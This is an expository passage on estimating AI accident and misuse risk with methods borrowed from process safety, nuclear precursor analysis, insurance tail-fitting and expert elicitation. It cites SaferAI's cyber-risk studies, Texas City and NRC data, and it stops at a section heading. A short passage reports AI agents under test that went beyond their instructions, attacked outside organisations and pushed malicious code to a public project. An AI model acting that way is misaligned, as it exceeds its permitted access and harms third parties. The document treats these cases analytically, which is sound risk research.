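Chemical engineers use a simpler version of the same method, called layer of protection analysis. The analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event, such as a valve failing, by the probability that each safeguard fails, which gives the frequency of a release. To get the frequency of a death, the analyst multiplies again by "conditional modifiers". For flammable gas, these are usually the probabilities that the gas ignites, that somebody is in the area (occupancy), and that a person there dies.

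Suppose gas gets past all the safeguards once in 100 years. If it ignites 30% of the time, somebody is nearby 10% of the time, and half of those fires are fatal, the frequency of a fatal fire is 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00015 a year, or about one in 6,700 years. The plant can support the 10% with its staff rota, but the rota understates how often somebody is nearby if operators go to look for the source when they smell gas. If somebody is nearby for 80% of releases, the frequency rises eightfold, to about one fatal fire in 830 years.

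Some of these factors have equivalents for AI agents. The probability that somebody relies on a wrong answer before anyone corrects it resembles occupancy, and a firm could measure it from its logs. But there is no table for how readily harm from an AI agent spreads, comparable to those a plant engineer can use to look up how readily a gas ignites.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

In 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, applied this kind of model to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Misuse doesn't count as an accident here, but the calculation has the same form. Expected yearly damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

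The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Break each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate those factors for a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as scores on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if an AI system reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

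An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried out the link between scores and probabilities. It used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, as the indicator for a single factor in an attack. The paper presents the resulting distribution as a way to get indicative probabilities for future models from their Cybench scores. Because the pilot covered only one factor, it could not show what happens to errors when estimates of several factors are multiplied.

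In the later full study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They divided each attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, whose 14 tactics include gaining access to a network and moving from one computer to another. They assumed that an attack succeeds only if every tactic in it succeeds.

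The researchers considered drawing a detailed attack tree, the cybersecurity version of a fault tree, for a typical network. They decided against it because networks differ too much, data on particular setups are sparse, and experts would have had to supply too many numbers. Instead, they asked for the probability that each tactic would succeed if the previous one had. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact chance of a successful attack if each tactic's chance of success depends only on whether the previous one succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers may use tactics in another order or repeat them.

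For the world without AI, the researchers drew on threat reports, crime statistics and case studies, and an expert reviewed each model. They tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities he was to check, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that a reviewer can catch a badly wrong number, though the test involved only one person reviewing one model.

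To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part. The experts considered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. The researchers typically asked how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step if it had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. For each factor and difficulty, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between them. The study followed a modified Delphi procedure, in which experts answer privately, discuss the results and answer again. Ten factors at five levels of difficulty would require 50 estimates per expert in each round, but the researchers skipped factors that already had a probability of at least 85%.

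At that rate, nine scenarios would have taken far too long. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, answer as five invented cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then looked through its answers for implausible values.

The next task was to turn each set of answers into a probability distribution. The researchers used beta distributions for probabilities, because these stay between 0 and 1 and can lean heavily to either side. For quantities such as damage, they used a related form called PERT, whose average is:

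**(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6**

In an invented example, an expert estimates the damage from one attack as $10,000 at the lowest, $50,000 most likely and $2 million at the highest. The average is about $368,000, more than seven times the most likely value. Reducing the highest value to $500,000 lowers the average to about $118,000, though the most likely value stays the same. The expected damage therefore depends heavily on the highest value, which is the expert's least certain answer.

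In seven of the study's nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage above the level without AI. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, the expected damage fell. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would cause friction for these attackers and might mislead them. But it had also given much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the original model, which lowered the averages, so the apparent benefit of AI in these two scenarios is at least partly a product of the method.

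The researchers could compare human experts with experts simulated by a language model on the small-business scenario. The model's probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for how much AI increased the total damage was in some cases more than ten times the model's, even though the probabilities were close. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

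*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) sets out a way to calculate risk from the paths along which an agent can fail. Experts still assign the method's parameters, and the paper leaves replacing those values with measurements from real deployments to future work.

### Many small judgements or one large one?

SaferAI's experts made dozens of judgements to reach a figure they could have estimated directly. Murray and colleagues argue that smaller questions are easier to answer because the expert does not have to keep several factors in mind, and that the finished model shows which steps hold attackers back. Two panels that disagree about the total can also find the step they disagree on. *Uncertain Judgements* (2006), a standard textbook on obtaining probabilities from experts, cites studies in favour of dividing the question, but they date from 1988 to 1996 and none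 concerned AI.

Murray and colleagues also give reasons to stop dividing an attack into smaller steps. An expert who knows how often criminals break into company networks has in effect allowed for every method, including those that a model listing the methods would miss. Experts asked about small steps may also imagine different attacks, so their combined answers may describe an attack that none of them had in mind. The researchers stop dividing a step when data exist on its outcome but not on how that outcome comes about.

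A more basic objection is that the total may depend on things that no single step includes. If AI makes ransomware more profitable, more criminals will take it up, and firms that lose enough money will improve their defences. An expert asked directly about next year's damage can allow for both responses, but a model that multiplies fixed factors includes them only if somebody adds the connections. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. The expert may overlook these responses too, and nobody could tell from the answer.

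The effect of errors depends on whether they tend in the same direction. If each step's estimate is typically wrong by a factor of three and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the product of three steps is typically wrong by a factor of about seven and the product of ten by about 32. If a direct judgement would typically be wrong by a factor of 100, dividing the question into three or ten steps is worthwhile. But if the panel is too optimistic by a factor of three at every step, the product of three steps is 27 times too low and the product of ten about 59,000 times too low.

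Having many steps can by itself produce a low probability. Someone who knows nothing about a sequence of ten events and gives each one an even chance gets 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, which is also the invented panel's estimate of the catastrophic share. Panels often hesitate to say that a safeguard is 95% likely to fail, even when the failures before it make that reasonable, and this hesitation lowers the result further with each step they judge.

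A panel can judge the total directly as well as step by step, then compare the results. If it judges the catastrophic share at 1% directly and its tree gives 0.1%, the members have either thought of something that the tree lacks or not considered how small the product of their own answers would be, and they have to work out which. This takes little extra work when the panel has already judged the steps, but SaferAI did not ask its experts for the total as well, so we cannot tell from its study which approach did better.

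### What a simulated interval contains

Each step's probability is uncertain, so the product is uncertain too. Monte Carlo simulation estimates how uncertain it is by drawing a value for every input from its distribution, calculating the result, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results form a 90% interval, which reflects the uncertainty the assessors assigned to the inputs and the way the model combines them.

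A preprint from June 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, shows how narrow such an interval can be. It estimates the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, using a model of six threats, each with two or three safeguards. For example, the researchers multiplied a 15% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself by the failure probabilities of three safeguards (60%, 40% and 45%) to get 1.6%. They added up the six products, ran the simulation 1,000 times, and obtained a median of 12.8% with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. They took the narrow interval as a sign that the result was robust under the model's assumptions.

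The interval is narrow mainly because the simulation draws every input independently. When one safeguard comes out weaker than expected in a given run, others usually come out stronger, and the differences cancel. Setting every threat and safeguard to the most favourable end of its range in the preprint gives about 4%, and setting them all to the least favourable end gives about 30%. The preprint's sensitivity test moved the six threat probabilities together but kept the safeguards fixed, and the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the 90% interval.

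The inputs probably move together. For example, "scalable alignment techniques" are a safeguard against three of the six threats, so if they work badly against one, they may well work badly against the others. The ranges themselves are also uncertain, which the simulation ignores. According to the preprint's notes, the researchers inferred many of them from sources that gave no such figure. Running the simulation a million times instead of 1,000 would make the curve smoother but barely change its width.

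SaferAI's simulation handles one part of this problem better by taking all the inputs in each run from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's answers together. Suppose one expert thinks each of the three steps in the agent example has a 5% chance of going wrong, and another thinks 20%. Multiplying the three chances gives catastrophic shares of 0.0125% and 0.8%, which average about 0.41%. If the simulation instead mixed the two experts' answers within a run, the average would be about 0.20%. Mixing roughly halves the estimate because fewer runs combine three pessimistic answers. How to weigh one expert against another is a separate problem.

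An interval of this kind usually describes an average, not what will happen in any one year. Murray and colleagues say that the randomness in their simulation reflects only uncertainty about the parameters, not chance in how events turn out. For the invented firm, such an interval would surround an expected loss of about $200 million a year, far more than the firm would lose in most years.

For the same reason, SaferAI's three-point estimates describe how unsure the experts were about the average damage from an attack, but not how much damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues think this omission probably makes their totals too low if a few enormous losses account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

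## What can justify a split of accidents by severity?

A panel that estimates that 0.1% of accidents would be catastrophic needs a reason for choosing that figure over 1% or 0.001%. It could use ratios of minor to major accidents in other industries, near misses, a curve fitted to past losses, or the record of a similar technology. Each involves an assumption about how observed accidents relate to a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

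### Ratios from past accidents

The best-known severity split comes from workplace safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he based this on work with around 1,500 organisations. Frank Bird revised the ratio in the 1960s, using 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies. According to OSHA Outreach Courses' *Safety Triangle*, his version has one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damage property and 600 near misses. Safety managers usually draw these ratios as a triangle with the serious injury at the top.

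An assessor could take a severity split from either triangle. The top level is one accident in 330 (about 0.3%) for Heinrich and one in 641 (about 0.16%) for Bird. But these shares depend on counting the bottom level as accidents. The Open University describes the 300 events in Heinrich's bottom level as accidents that damaged property, so they would count under a definition that requires harm. Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, treat them as near misses. Leaving them out raises the share of major injuries to one in 30, or 3.3%.

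Heinrich's data are no longer available, so nobody can use them to settle the matter. Yorio and Moore cite a healthcare study that found no fixed ratio between levels, and several studies elsewhere that did find one. Neither triangle has a separate level for accidents that kill dozens of people, so an assessor who wanted to estimate the share of accidents that are catastrophic would have to extend the pattern upwards without data.

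Many safety professionals reject the triangle because they think minor and fatal accidents have different causes. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Michael Taubitz, a former safety director at General Motors, said that the hazards killing the company's workers had nothing to do with the sprains and strains in its injury reports. He struggled to convince senior managers, who believed that nearly eliminating minor injuries would also eliminate deaths.

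Records from US mines between 2000 and 2012 partly support him. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) reports that handling materials caused 46% of permanent disabilities and 34% of injuries that cost working days, but was not among the ten most common causes of death. Vehicles and other powered haulage caused 29% of deaths and 10% of the injuries that cost working days. Roof falls made up 73% of near misses and 9% of deaths, partly because a mine has to report an unplanned roof fall even if nobody is hurt, but not a heavy load that a worker almost dropped.

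The usual example of the triangle's failure is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Operators restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any, while faulty instruments hid the rising level. The liquid overflowed through a stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring another 180. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that the refinery's very low injury rate had misled BP about the risk of a disaster.

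Eight months before the explosion, the refinery's managers had told BP's head of refining that their injury rate was the "best ever". A ruptured pipe had caused a $30 million fire that March, but the fire injured nobody, so it did not affect the injury rate. Deaths barely affected the rate either, because BP counted each death as a single injury. An independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state, also concluded that BP had misread its improving injury rates, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. The Board later found the same preoccupation with worker injuries before the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, as Insurance Journal (2012) reported.

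Anyone who multiplied the refinery's injury rate by a fixed ratio would have concluded that major accidents were becoming rarer. Better gloves and handrails prevent minor injuries but don't stop a tower from overflowing, so a successful campaign against minor injuries changes the ratio of major accidents to minor ones. In 2010 the oil industry adopted a standard with separate indicators for process safety, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

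Defenders of Heinrich reply that his critics take the numbers too literally. They see frequent small accidents as a sign of a badly run workplace, which is also more likely to have a large accident. Moore and colleagues tested this on 27,466 mines, using each mine's record in one year to predict whether it would have a fatal event the next.

| Change in the mine's record | Effect on the chance of a fatal event next year | Effect after allowing for hours worked |
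|---|---|---|
| One more near miss | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |
| One more reportable injury, no working days lost | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| One more injury with working days lost | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| One more permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |

Mines with more total hours worked have more accidents of every kind. After allowing for this, Moore and colleagues still found that near misses and disabling injuries predicted deaths, though much more weakly. The steady increase with severity that a triangle requires appeared when they sorted mines by total working days lost, but not when they used these categories.

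These results could help a regulator decide which mines to inspect first. They are less informative about catastrophes, because the researchers recorded only whether a mine had a fatal event in a given year. The explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, which killed 29 people, therefore counted the same as a single death. The researchers chose this measure so that one disaster would not bias the results, but it means their study cannot show whether minor accidents predict disasters of that size.

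### Precursors

Some near misses are much better evidence than others. Wolters Kluwer's *classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality* summarizes a Campbell Institute white paper that proposes separating out the incidents in the triangle that could have killed someone. The white paper argues that these incidents have different causes from the rest.

Texas City had several such incidents in the years before the explosion. The same stack had eight serious releases of flammable material, and the tower overfilled to some degree during most startups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated them. If the eight releases were alike and independent, and none became a disaster, the equation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 31% on the chance that the next one would. The injury rate did not show that the risk could be that high.

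The NRC has collected near misses of this kind since 1979. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on the recommendation of a group that had reviewed the Reactor Safety Study. In this programme, a precursor is an event that would have led to core damage if further safeguards had failed.

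NRC staff first screen the reports that plants must file when something goes wrong. Of the 165 reports in 2024, they screened out 141 and analyzed 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). For each event they analyze, they calculate the conditional probability of core damage. They use a model of the plant, treating whatever failed in the event as failed and giving the other safeguards their usual chances of failure.

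Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid while one of its two emergency generators is out for repair. The other generator fails to start once in 50 attempts, and the last means of cooling the core fails once in 100. If those failures are independent, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/100, or 1 in 5,000. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. An NRC report covering a decade with 138 precursors lists the 2002 discovery of degraded conditions at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as the most recent significant one.

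The programme's results show how precursors can support a split of accidents by severity. The programme covered 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*.

| Conditional probability of core damage | Number of events above it |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 262 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
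| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 |

Adding up the conditional probabilities of all the events gives the number of core damage accidents to expect from them. The table gives only ranges, and adding up their lower and upper ends puts the total between about 0.36 and 3.6. Dividing by 63,005 gives a core damage share between 6 and 57 in a million. US commercial reactors had one core melt in those years, at Three Mile Island, and one in 63,005 is 16 in a million, which falls within that range. This is a weak check because the accident is presumably one of the three events in the bottom row.

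The estimate uses much more information than the single accident provides, but less than 63,005 events might suggest, because three events contribute about 84% of the total. These are the three with probabilities above 1 in 10, and they include a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A reanalysis that halved their probabilities would cut the estimate by about 40%.

Precursor analysis also depends on the model of the plant. If the model leaves out a way for the remaining safeguards to fail together, the conditional probability will be too low, and the staff may screen out an event that nearly ended in disaster. For the invented firm, the panel judged that an accident that has already spread to other firms has a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe. Observing such accidents would show how often the agents cause them, but the 10% would still be the panel's judgement.

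### Fitting a curve to losses

Insurers often work with the size of losses and leave the causes aside. In many fields large losses follow, at least roughly, a power law:

**P(loss > x) ∝ x^(−α)**

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and α is the tail exponent, which determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. If α = 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. If α = 0.5, it is about three times as rare, because 10^0.5 ≈ 3.16.

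In the invented panel's split, 10% of accidents cost at least $1 million and 1% cost at least $100 million. The loss rises a hundredfold while the probability falls tenfold, so α = 0.5. Between $100 million and $100 billion, the loss rises a thousandfold but the probability again falls only tenfold, to 0.1%, so α drops to 1/3. The panel therefore assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that the tail becomes heavier at the top. The next table keeps the panel's 1% at $100 million and extends it to $100 billion with different exponents.

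| Tail exponent α | A tenfold loss is rarer by a factor of | Catastrophic share | Average wait for a catastrophe at 2 accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.2 | 0.1% | 500 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.032% | 1,600 years |
| 1 | 10 | 0.001% | 50,000 years |
| 2 | 100 | 0.000001% | 50 million years |

Assessors can estimate the exponent from recorded losses. A standard method takes the n losses above some threshold m and calculates:

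**α = n ÷ (sum of ln(x/m) over those losses x)**

The standard error is about α/√n. Suppose a thousand firms like the invented one pool a year of accidents and find 20 that cost more than $100 million, and the formula gives α = 0.5. The 95% interval for α then runs from about 0.28 to 0.72, so the catastrophic share could be anywhere from 0.007% to 0.14%. That is a factor of 20, even assuming that the power law holds all the way up.

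With an exponent of 1 or less, the expected loss is also infinite unless someone sets a maximum loss. At α = 0.5, each tenfold band of losses contributes about three times as much as the band below it. Losses between $100 million and $100 billion would add about $31 million to the expected loss per accident. If losses could reach $10 trillion, that figure would rise to about $315 million, although the firm's records would look the same.

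The objection to Heinrich's triangle also applies to the curve. Accidents that cost $100 million may involve one firm and one bad decision, while a $100 billion accident may require a failure that spreads across an industry. If so, a line fitted to the smaller losses would predict the larger ones poorly. The curve can also overstate large losses when there is a limit on how much can be lost. For example, an accident confined to one company's records cannot destroy much more than those records are worth.

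Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a theoretical argument that AI losses might follow a power law. He models a system with a single control parameter, such as the computing power devoted to it. The loss is zero until the parameter passes a critical value, when the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be very large. Under some assumptions about how the parameter varies, the losses have a power-law tail. Perrier acknowledges that the probability of extreme parameter values might fall off exponentially instead, which would thin the tail. The model gives a reason to consider heavy tails, but it uses no data and so doesn't provide a value for α.

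### Borrowing from similar systems

When a technology has too few losses to fit a curve, an assessor can borrow one from something that resembles it. Perrier calls these "lookalike" distributions and describes two ways of using them in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025). An assessor can start with the record of the system that AI is replacing, then refit the curve as AI data arrive and switch to a heavier-tailed one if the fit is poor. Alternatively, the assessor can take the record of an older kind of automation and add a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure:

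**P(loss > x) = (1 − ε) × P(borrowed loss > x) + ε × P(extreme loss > x)**

Suppose the invented firm borrows the record of mistakes by human staff, in which no plausible mistake costs $100 billion. The panel sets ε at 2% and judges that 5% of extreme failures would cost that much. The catastrophic share is then 2% × 5% = 0.1%. The human record supplies a realistic distribution of ordinary losses, but the catastrophic share comes entirely from the panel's two numbers. Perrier likewise suggests that experts choose ε and the shape of the extreme part.

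Perrier tried the method on an imaginary delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. When he linked the stages with a copula, replacing all three with AI cut the chance of a total above 30 (in arbitrary units of cost or time) from 17% to 5%, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. On those assumptions, AI would make large losses rarer but the largest ones worse, so a firm that tracked only how often the total exceeded 30 would think AI had made it safer.

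He also modelled the business as a Markov chain, in which each stage moves between states such as normal operation and major failure with set probabilities. In this model, full use of AI raised the chance of a total above 100 from 4% to 11%, so the two models give opposite results on whether AI makes large losses rarer or more common. Neither uses observations of real AI systems, and the results follow from the inputs, which included roughly a 2% chance of extreme failure in forecasting. Perrier intended that input to make the tail heavier, but it hardly does, because the "extreme" forecasting errors average about 3.7 while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10.

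The choice of lookalike matters at least as much as the mathematics. An employee who misreads an instruction makes one mistake at a time, and colleagues may notice before it happens again, whereas a thousand copies of an AI agent can misread it in the same minute. Cloud outages are more like AI failures in this respect because they hit many customers at once, but an outage stops work, while an agent that goes wrong can keep going and make things worse. Trying several lookalikes will at least show an assessor how much the estimated share of catastrophic accidents depends on the choice.

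### What AI records offer

Public databases of AI incidents can overstate the share of accidents that are catastrophic. Many of their entries come from news stories, and journalists are more likely to write about a death or a large loss than about a corrupted spreadsheet. Suppose 10,000 accidents follow the invented panel's split exactly, with 9,000 minor, 900 serious, 90 severe and 10 catastrophic. If the press reports one in 1,000 of the minor accidents, 10% of the serious ones, 90% of the severe ones and all the catastrophic ones, a database of the reported accidents will contain 9, 90, 81 and 10. Catastrophic accidents will then make up 5.3% of the entries, which is 53 times their true share.

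An assessor could correct for this if the reporting rates were known, but nobody counts the accidents that go unreported. Secrecy can also cause the opposite error, for instance if firms settle large claims privately. Data on US mines avoid some of these problems because the law lists the events that mines must report, including some that hurt nobody, and the hours people worked are also recorded. A news database has neither a fixed rule for inclusion nor a measure of exposure, but it can still help a panel learn what kinds of accident happen instead of having to imagine them.

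Safety benchmarks have a fixed set of cases, but few grade the severity of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 166, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. Of these, 14 justify their levels with earlier research, industry standards or AI companies' usage policies. The other 22 rely on their designers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

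Even a well-justified scale doesn't settle how much worse one level is than the next. The same paper tests how language models respond to teenagers in distress, using a four-level scale from a clinical assessment. Experts assigned levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the step from level 2 to level 3 counts six times as much as the step from 0 to 1. With equal steps, a model with many mild failures might look worse than one with a few severe ones. This problem largely disappears when accidents are measured in money or deaths, but benchmarks rarely record either.

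Records of AI agents breaking into other people's systems may be the most informative. In 2026 developers and AISI disclosed several cases in which agents under test had attacked outside organisations without permission. An analyst following the NRC's method would treat these cases as precursors and ask which safeguards failed, which held, and how likely the ones that held were to fail too.

In the AISI tests, for example, the agent had already gone beyond its instructions, and its malicious code stayed out of a public project only because a maintainer refused it. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe from that point, an analyst would need the probabilities that the maintainer approves the code, that many firms install it, and that nobody removes it before it does enormous damage. The analyst might measure the first by sending maintainers harmless test submissions, with their managers'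 consent, but would have to rely largely on judgement for the other two.

The disclosed cases can help reveal an implausible severity split. If agents broke into ten outside organisations in a year and each case counted as harm that had spread to other firms, the invented panel's 10% would imply about one $100 billion accident. The cases are a poor basis for estimating accident frequency, however, because test conditions differ from ordinary use and the public hears only about intrusions that somebody detected and chose to disclose.

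A panel that finds this prediction absurd has to either lower the 10% or explain why the intrusions were less dangerous than the accidents it had in mind, perhaps because testers were watching and could shut the agents down. Lowering the 10% to 0.1% would reduce the catastrophic share to 0.001%, the same share that a tail exponent of 1 gave.

### When frequency and severity rise together

So far the severity split has been a fixed property of a system, while the number of accidents varies with use. For AI agents the two may change together, because some decisions affect both.

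Wider access mainly raises the number of accidents. In the study of teenagers in distress, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time in scenarios involving a suicide attempt. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers were assumed to use it. These are estimates of exposure, not injuries. Wider access can also make accidents more severe if a tool that specialists used carefully reaches people who cannot recognize a dangerous mistake.

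Greater autonomy affects both quantities more directly. An agent that works for a day without supervision has more chances to go wrong than one that stops for approval every few minutes, and a mistake in the first hour can grow for the rest of the day. Suppose the invented firm gives its agents more freedom. Accidents double to 4 a year, the chance that nobody stops an agent promptly rises from 10% to 20%, and the chance that the harm then spreads also rises from 10% to 20%. The catastrophic share becomes 20% × 20% × 10% = 0.4%, so the firm should expect a catastrophe about every 63 years instead of every 500. An assessor who updated the accident frequency but kept the old split would have estimated one every 250 years.

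Splitting accidents by severity is also harder when many copies of one model are running, because the same event can count towards either frequency or severity. If a bad update makes 1,000 copies each cause a $10,000 loss on the same morning, an assessor could record 1,000 minor accidents or one accident costing $10 million. Recording them separately raises the accident frequency and makes the split look milder, although the total loss is the same. The assessor therefore has to define when losses with a common cause count as one accident.

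The link also matters when the panel is unsure how firms will use their agents. The average frequency of catastrophe is then:

**average accident frequency × average catastrophic share + covariance**

The covariance is positive when high accident frequencies tend to go with high catastrophic shares. Suppose there is a 90% chance that firms will supervise their agents closely, in which case each firm has one accident a year and a catastrophic share of 0.01%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that they will not, in which case each has 11 accidents a year and a share of 0.91%. The averages are 2 accidents a year and a share of 0.1%, and multiplying them gives 0.002 catastrophes a year. Multiplying frequency by share in each case and then averaging the results by probability gives about 0.01, or one catastrophe every 99 years.

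The two quantities can also move in opposite directions, for example when users trust a more reliable model with more important work. A panel can allow for either pattern by describing a few ways firms might use the agents and judging accident frequency and the severity split together for each. This takes more of the experts' time than asking for one average for each quantity, but the panel cannot tell from two averages alone whether the true figure is 0.002 or 0.01.

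## How are experts asked, and how does the question shape the answer?

Most of the methods described so far end with a number that somebody has to judge, such as the invented panel's 10% chance that nobody reverses the harm in time. Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting such numbers from experts. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published estimates of the likelihood of events such as human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They recommended wider use of structured elicitation, and found that researchers often keep citing estimates from badly applied methods when sounder ones exist.

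### From the question to a number

The organisers first have to define the event precisely enough that two people reading the same news report would agree on whether it had happened. For the invented firm, they would have to say whose losses count towards the $100 billion, over what period, and when several losses from one fault count as one accident. The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts from AI experts and from people with good forecasting records. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This borderline case did not count, because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

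The organisers then give every expert the same evidence, such as accident counts, near misses and the results of drills. Otherwise, two experts may disagree only because one knows about an incident the other has never heard of. Practice questions with known answers help people who rarely put numbers on their beliefs.

Each expert then answers alone, in writing, and gives reasons, because if the most senior person speaks first, the others tend to move towards that person's figure. For a quantity such as the damage from an attack, organisers often ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the middle one, because people who start with a best guess tend to set the range too close to it. For a small probability, organisers can show each expert what the answer implies. For example, the invented panel's 0.1% implies two $100 billion losses a year among 1,000 firms.

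The experts then see one another's answers and discuss the largest differences. An expert who said 1% may know of a way for harm to spread that the others overlooked, or may have been counting a different kind of accident. Everyone then answers again in private, so nobody has to defend an earlier figure in front of colleagues, and the organisers combine the second set of answers.

In the Delphi method, experts answer remotely and anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds the organisers send them a summary of everyone's figures and reasons. Rank matters less because nobody knows who said what, and hundreds of people can take part. But the experts cannot question one another directly, so a misunderstanding can go uncorrected through every round.

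Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, statisticians at the University of Sheffield, developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) for a small group that meets with a facilitator. The members write down their judgements privately, then compare and argue about them. They then agree on a single probability distribution, the one a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. No member has to adopt it as a personal belief. Agreeing on one distribution spares the organisers from choosing an averaging formula, but a forceful member or a weak facilitator can distort the result.

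SHELF probably suits the invented panel better, because the experts need to challenge each other's reasons for their estimates of the catastrophic share. A Delphi study is more practical when there are dozens of questions and no small group knows enough to answer them all.

### Combining tiny probabilities

If the experts disagree, someone has to average their answers. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product, which amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude. The two means are usually close for probabilities between 20% and 60%, but they can be very far apart for tiny probabilities.

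Suppose five experts put the catastrophic share at 1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%. The table also shows what happens if one of them changes their estimate.

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| The original five answers | 0.24% | 0.025% |
| The highest answer rises from 1% to 10% | 2.0% | 0.040% |
| The lowest answer falls from one in a million to one in a billion | 0.24% | 0.0063% |

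At two accidents a year, the arithmetic mean of the original panel's answers implies a catastrophe about every 207 years, while the geometric mean implies one about every 2,000 years. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert. The geometric mean gives an unworried expert as much influence as a worried one, and a single answer of zero makes it zero.

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one expert is right and nobody has any idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Real panels don't fit either assumption very well. For an insurer covering the expected loss, the arithmetic mean is usually safer, because a 20% chance that the worried expert is right adds a great deal to that loss, however low the others' figures are.

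Averaging experts' estimates is a poor response when they differ very widely. Beard and colleagues mention two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. If the gap were exactly seven orders, the arithmetic mean would be about half the higher estimate, and the geometric mean would be about 1/3,200 of it. It would be more useful to find out which of the model's inputs the researchers disagreed about.

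The choice of average also affects published estimates of AI risk. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their mean answer was 16.2% and their median was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high answers.

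### The pull towards equal shares

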